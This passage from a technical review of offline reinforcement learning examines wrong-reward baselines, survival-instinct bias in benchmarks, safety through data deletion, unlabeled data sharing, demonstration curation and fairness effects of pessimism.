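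These experiments can show that a method fails. When 20% of the labels are wrong, DPPO's score on hopper-medium-expert drops from 108.1 to 28.9, so its training evidently depends on something in the labels. A stable score is harder to interpret, because the method may have recovered the right preferences despite the errors, or the preferences may not have mattered. For SARA, the method Rajaram and colleagues propose, the correlation between learned and true rewards is better evidence of robustness than the score. On walker2d-medium-expert with 20% of labels wrong, that correlation is 0.81 for SARA and 0.11 for the Preference Transformer, but SARA's policy scores about a point lower. Rajaram and colleagues list their exclusive use of D4RL as a limitation and recommend tests on other benchmarks.

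### Reporting wrong-reward baselines

Li and colleagues propose training each algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true one. Reporting this wrong-reward baseline beside the ordinary score would help readers separate the effect of maximizing returns from the effects of pessimism and data bias.

The difference between the two scores measures how much the correct labels add for a given algorithm, dataset and settings. If an algorithm already scores 95 with zero rewards, correct rewards can add little, however well it uses them. A small difference can therefore mean that the algorithm ignores rewards, or that the dataset leaves it little room to improve. Results from several algorithms on the same data make these two cases easier to tell apart.

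The choice of wrong reward also matters, because an algorithm that maximizes rewards well may score lower when they are negated. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scores 36 points higher with true rewards than with zero rewards, and 53 points higher than with negated ones. The difference from zero rewards is more useful for judging a benchmark, and the best score with wrong rewards matters more than the worst. Shin and colleagues use the best substitute to calculate their degradation percentage, while Li and colleagues use the worst for their bias estimate, which suits a question about robustness.

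Many papers already report a behaviour-cloning score, which is a partial substitute for a zero-reward baseline. The two are the same for AWR, but for ATAC the behaviour-cloning score can be far too low, as the results on hopper-medium showed.

Testing with wrong rewards takes a moderate amount of extra computation and no new data. An evaluation on 15 datasets with ten seeds takes 150 training runs per algorithm. Adding zero rewards brings this to 300, and adding all three wrong rewards brings it to 600. The runs with original and wrong rewards must use the same recorded transitions, though, because removing terminal transitions can change a score by more than changing the rewards does.

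It is harder to decide how to tune the baseline. If researchers keep the settings they chose for the true reward, the baseline shows how that exact program would perform without useful labels. If they tune it separately by the true score, as Li and colleagues did, it shows roughly how much of the score a well-tuned version could reach. Researchers need the second kind of baseline to claim that a dataset requires the reward, because better settings might raise the score without useful labels. Choi and colleagues used one standard configuration of IQL, so their low scores are weaker evidence for such a claim than if they had tried seriously to raise them.

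### Biased data outside benchmarks

Real datasets can be biased too. Hospitals record the decisions of trained staff, and engineers stop a robot before it breaks. Li and colleagues expect such one-sided data in many fields and see it as an opportunity to use offline RL where good rewards are hard to obtain. An algorithm that benefits from this bias can therefore be useful, and a benchmark without the bias could undervalue pessimism.

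When someone is choosing an algorithm for data like the benchmark's, only the final policy matters, so the score is a reasonable guide. But the score alone doesn't show whether the reward or the data produced the result. A paper that presents a better way to learn rewards therefore needs to test it on data where the reward affects how well the policy performs.

Even when choosing an algorithm for practical use, the bias in the benchmark has to resemble the bias in the application. In the hopper data, the long trajectories are the good ones. A hospital's records may be longest for the sickest patients, so an algorithm that does well on the hopper by staying on long trajectories could do badly there. Li and colleagues suggest deliberately designing benchmarks with or without positive bias. This seems better than removing the bias everywhere, because users could see how an algorithm performs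 in both situations, provided the designers label which benchmarks have the bias.

### Several tasks from the same recordings

A benchmark can also limit the problem by requiring incompatible behaviours from one dataset. Shin and colleagues did this with a cart that carries a swinging pole. They recorded 1,000 random trajectories, each 200 steps long, and used preferences to teach three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. The learned policies balanced the pole for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the data. They spun it clockwise for 128 steps and anticlockwise for 190, compared with about 72 for each in the data. The pole can't spin both ways at once, so a bias in the recordings could help with one direction only at the expense of the other.

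OGBench, which Park, Frans and colleagues released in 2024, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It tests goal-conditioned learning, in which the policy receives a goal as an input, and it uses several test goals for each dataset. A policy that only stays within the data does not adjust its behaviour to the goal it is given. The survival instinct should therefore help much less than it does on the hopper, as Shin and colleagues found in the mazes they tested. OGBench also offers versions with one fixed goal and ordinary rewards, where the data may happen to be biased towards that goal.

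OGBench's design avoids the effect, but the benchmark does not appear to publish wrong-reward baselines that would measure it. No major offline RL benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to report such baselines routinely. Their use has spread mainly among researchers who learn rewards from preferences. Papers that introduce new offline algorithms could also report them on the datasets they already use.

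## Choosing the data instead of the reward

A bias that makes a benchmark hard to interpret can be useful to someone choosing the training data. Li and colleagues suggest steering an agent with deliberately biased data and only a rough reward. They note that such an agent could learn from good examples alone, so a medical system could learn to avoid harm without records of harmed patients.

### Safety by deletion

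Li and colleagues' Corollary 2 applies their main theorem to safety. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, then with high probability the learner visits only safe states under any reward labels for which it is sufficiently pessimistic.

Li and colleagues consider both conditions mild, because one can delete the unsafe states after recording. But the deletion may leave no safe policy that stays within the data. Suppose every recording of a delivery robot crosses a wet patch of floor. Once those steps are deleted, every recorded route stops at the edge of the patch, and a pessimistic learner has no good way to continue.

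To test the corollary, Li and colleagues used 16 Safety Gymnasium datasets from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Two simulated robots, a point and a car, have to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles, with each task at two levels of difficulty. Every recorded step has a reward and a cost, which is positive when the robot breaks a safety rule. Li and colleagues deleted all transitions with a positive cost and trained ordinary ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with three seeds. They kept the correct rewards, so the experiment tests safety but not the effect of wrong rewards.

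The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's normalized cost was at or below the benchmark's limit of 1. The last four rows come from Liu and colleagues' results.

| Method | How it uses the safety costs | Tasks within the limit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | To delete unsafe steps | 9 |
| PSPI | To delete unsafe steps | 6 |
| Best specialized method for each task | To train towards a cost target | 7 |
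| BCQ-Lag, the best single specialized method | To train towards a cost target | 5 |
| Behaviour cloning, all data | Not at all | 6 |
| Behaviour cloning, safe trajectories only | To select trajectories | 13 |

One of the nine tasks on which ATAC stays within the limit has a cost that rounds to 1.00. ATAC does well for an algorithm with no safety term, especially since the specialized row takes the best of five algorithms on each task. But ATAC earns less reward than the specialized method on four of the six tasks where both stay within the limit.

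Li and colleagues left behaviour cloning out of their comparison. When it is included, cloning only the safe trajectories keeps the robots within the limit on 13 tasks, and cloning all the trajectories does as well as PSPI. Selecting the data therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the results don't show that pessimism adds much more safety. ATAC does earn more reward on seven of its nine tasks than the policy cloned from safe trajectories.

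The cost targets also make the comparison unequal. Liu and colleagues evaluated each method at limits of 20, 40 and 80 on the total cost of an episode, divided the cost by the limit, and averaged the three ratios. The specialized methods can adjust to each limit, whereas ATAC and PSPI produce one policy regardless. For a policy with total cost $C$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40} + \frac{C}{80}\right) = \frac{C}{34.29}.$$

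A policy with a total cost of 30 therefore passes, although the strictest limit is 20. If we convert the published scores back to total costs, ATAC meets that limit on only one task, with a cost of about 17, and PSPI meets it on none. The corollary predicts almost no unsafe steps, so even ATAC's result on that task falls short of it.

On all four circle tasks, ATAC and PSPI incur costs 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets make safe learning hard, since other methods struggle with them too. That is plausible for the car, where even copying safe trajectories fails. But for the point robot, copying safe trajectories gives costs of 0.16 and 0.99, so those datasets contain safe behaviour that ATAC and PSPI missed. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues deleted single steps from unsafe trajectories and kept the rest, including the approach to the danger.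 The learner then has to give the missing steps a low value and propagate that value back to the steps before them.

Li and colleagues also used the measured costs and rewards to choose among four settings for each task, and apparently reported results from the same three seeds they used to make that choice. They call the results preliminary and expect better filtering to help.

Later work on safe offline learning often removes or sorts whole trajectories. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit, then trains a model that takes the remaining cost allowance as an input. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones and learns from both. A policy trained on the desirable trajectories alone still earned high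 rewards at relatively low cost. However, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) still proposes a specialized method, which can adapt to different cost limits, unlike a fixed deletion rule.

### Data without reward labels

A designer may have a few recordings with rewards and many without. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried giving every unlabeled transition the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero. They called this unlabeled data sharing (UDS).

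The method is easiest to justify when the labelled steps are a random sample of all steps. If a tenth of the steps have labels, the average label for any action is a tenth of its true reward. Every policy's return shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The learner also gets ten times as much data on how actions change the state.

Labelling the extra data with a reward of zero can also work when the behaviour in it is poor, because its true rewards are low anyway. On long tasks, a large amount of this data can help despite the false rewards. Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from limited data grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the error from false rewards grows only linearly.

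They tested these predictions on the hopper with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The table gives normalized scores averaged over ten seeds.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | All data, zero for missing rewards | All data, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
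| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

In the last row, only transitions from an untrained policy have rewards above zero, yet the learner hops almost as well as an expert. The survival instinct could explain this, but imitation could explain it equally well, since 99% of the transitions came from the expert.

The method lowers the score in two rows, for different reasons. Adding medium data to expert data lowers the score just as much with true rewards, so the false labels are not the cause. With medium and random data, true rewards would have raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, while zeros lowered it to 9.9. Yu and colleagues more than recovered this loss by keeping only the unlabelled transitions with high values under a pessimistic Q-function, which brought the score to 33.2.

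A more obvious approach is to learn a reward from the labelled data and use it to label the rest. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, this scored 0.0, compared with 82.7 for labelling the rest with zero reward and 17.2 for using the labelled data alone. Yu and colleagues explain that a learned reward is sometimes too high, and training then favours policies that exploit the error. Labelling with zero avoids this because zero is the lowest possible reward, so it never overestimates the true one.

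Later methods keep this caution but use more of the information in the labels. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns a reward and subtracts a penalty where the estimate is uncertain. It proves that this beats using the labelled data alone if the unlabelled data are of at least moderate size or quality. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a lower bound on the reward, rather than on the Q-function or the transitions, and applies the method to deep brain stimulation.

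*SR-Reward* (2025) builds a reward from expert demonstrations. The reward is higher for state-action pairs that the expert visits often and lower for pairs far from the demonstrations. It therefore encourages the agent to stay near the data, whereas Li and colleagues rely on the learning algorithm to do this.

If labels are expensive, one can also choose which ones to collect. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies this choice for data that start with no rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) builds on that line of work and also uses the collected labels to train a reward model. The survival instinct suggests that labels would be most valuable where several recorded behaviours can all continue to the end of the episode, and less valuable where every alternative soon leaves the data.

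### How varied the data should be

Li and colleagues say that, contrary to common belief, diverse data can hurt when good rewards are unavailable. They cite, among others, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* for recording as much varied behaviour as possible.

Yarats and colleagues used nine exploration methods to collect data in simulated environments without a task reward. They then calculated the correct reward for each recorded step and trained offline on the labeled data. TD3, an online algorithm with no pessimism, usually beat three algorithms designed for offline learning. On a two-legged walker, average performance over four tasks was 106% higher with exploratory data than with data from an agent trained only to stand.

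The two positions are compatible because they assume different rewards. Suppose one dataset's support contains another's, so that every policy that stays within the narrow data also stays within the broad data. Write $\Pi_{\text{narrow}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{broad}}$ for the two sets of in-support policies. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{broad}}} V_r^\pi \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{narrow}}} V_r^\pi \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{broad}}} V_r^\pi \le \min_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{narrow}}} V_r^\pi.$$

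With correct rewards and enough data, the learner gets close to the highest true return the data allow, so broader support can only help. Broader support can only hurt if the rewards are negated, because the learner is then drawn towards the lowest true return. For example, if narrow data allow true returns from 60 to 70 and broad data allow 0 to 100, switching to the broad data raises the return from 70 to 100 with correct rewards but lowers it from 60 to 0 with negated ones.

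ATAC's hopper scores show the same reversal. With true rewards, they were higher on the varied medium-replay data than on the narrower medium data, but with zero rewards they were lower. The datasets also differ in size and in the quality of the recorded behaviour, so variety may not be the only cause.

A designer who can calculate the reward and wants to reuse the recordings for several tasks should therefore explore widely, while one with a single task and an unreliable reward is probably better off recording only acceptable ways of doing it. A mixture may serve the first designer nearly as well as pure exploration, since TD3 did almost as well on new tasks when only a quarter of the data was exploratory as when all of it was.

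Exploration can also collect data that doesn't help with the task. When a simulated arm had to reach for a target, purely random movements produced better data than any of the eight more sophisticated exploration methods, which drove the arm out of its workspace.

### Selecting robot demonstrations

Robotics researchers have recently worked hard on deciding which demonstrations to keep. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a first policy, let the robot try the task, and fit a classifier that separates successful attempts from failures. They then use the classifier to discard unreliable demonstrations. The final policy's success rate was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on all the data.

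*Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each recorded step helps a policy reproduce a small set of good demonstrations. It filters out failures and also selects useful recordings from DROID, a large collection made in many places. *CUPID* (2025) uses a related estimate, and on a bookshelf task its filter removes demonstrations that would teach the robot a misleading correlation.

Filtering doesn't always help. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), removing half the demonstrations improved most results, but keeping them all worked slightly better for putting a pen in a cup. The paper suggests that this harder task needs more data, even from poor demonstrations, to learn to interpret what the robot sees. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) predicts that selecting for quality will beat selecting for diversity when a dataset mixes good and bad demonstrations.

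These projects train imitation policies, and a pessimistic learner might need a different filter. Removing 90% of the bad demonstrations makes an imitator copy them much less often, but a pessimistic learner with a misleading reward could still follow the remaining 10%, because they show a complete way through the task. For the pessimistic learner, it may be enough to cut off the endings of the bad demonstrations and keep their useful beginnings. An imitator would copy those beginnings, including any mistakes in them. As of the end of 2026, no robotics group appears to have compared the two kinds of filter using deliberately poor rewards.

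### What new rewards cannot repair

Choosing the data also preserves mistakes. Li and colleagues expect social biases to survive relabelling, and they can do so even when every group appears in the records. Suppose a treatment is better than the alternative by 0.1 for every patient. The records contain 10,000 cases of the alternative in each of two groups, but 10,000 cases of the treatment in the first group and only 25 in the second. With a count penalty of $1/\sqrt n$, the learner subtracts 0.01 from the treatment's value in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so it chooses the alternative for the second group.

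The learner therefore recommends the treatment only to the first group, even though every reward is correct. More records would fix this, and in this example 83 treated patients in the second group would be enough. Weaker pessimism would too, but it would also make the learner more likely to act on little evidence.

Work on fairness in medicine has started to address such problems in the data and in the constraints on the policy. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) transform the records before training, aiming for a policy that would treat a person the same way if they had belonged to another group. They prove that the method works under an assumption about the noise in the data and check it in simulations. No such transformation can show how a group responds to a treatment it never received, unless one assumes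 that the groups respond alike.

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) estimates each patient's risk of harm, restricts the choice among nine interventions to those judged safe, and sets fairness targets across groups. The risk estimates come from recorded outcomes, so unrecorded harm in some group could make an unsafe choice look safe.

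Restricting a policy to the data also limits how good it can become. The learner can combine parts of different recordings, so it may do better than any one of them, but it can't discover a better dose that no doctor ever prescribed. More exploration raises this limit only if it adds behavior that a better policy needs. In the experiments of Yarats and colleagues, policies for a running robot stayed well below the best known performance even with correct rewards, probably because the exploring agents had rarely run fast.
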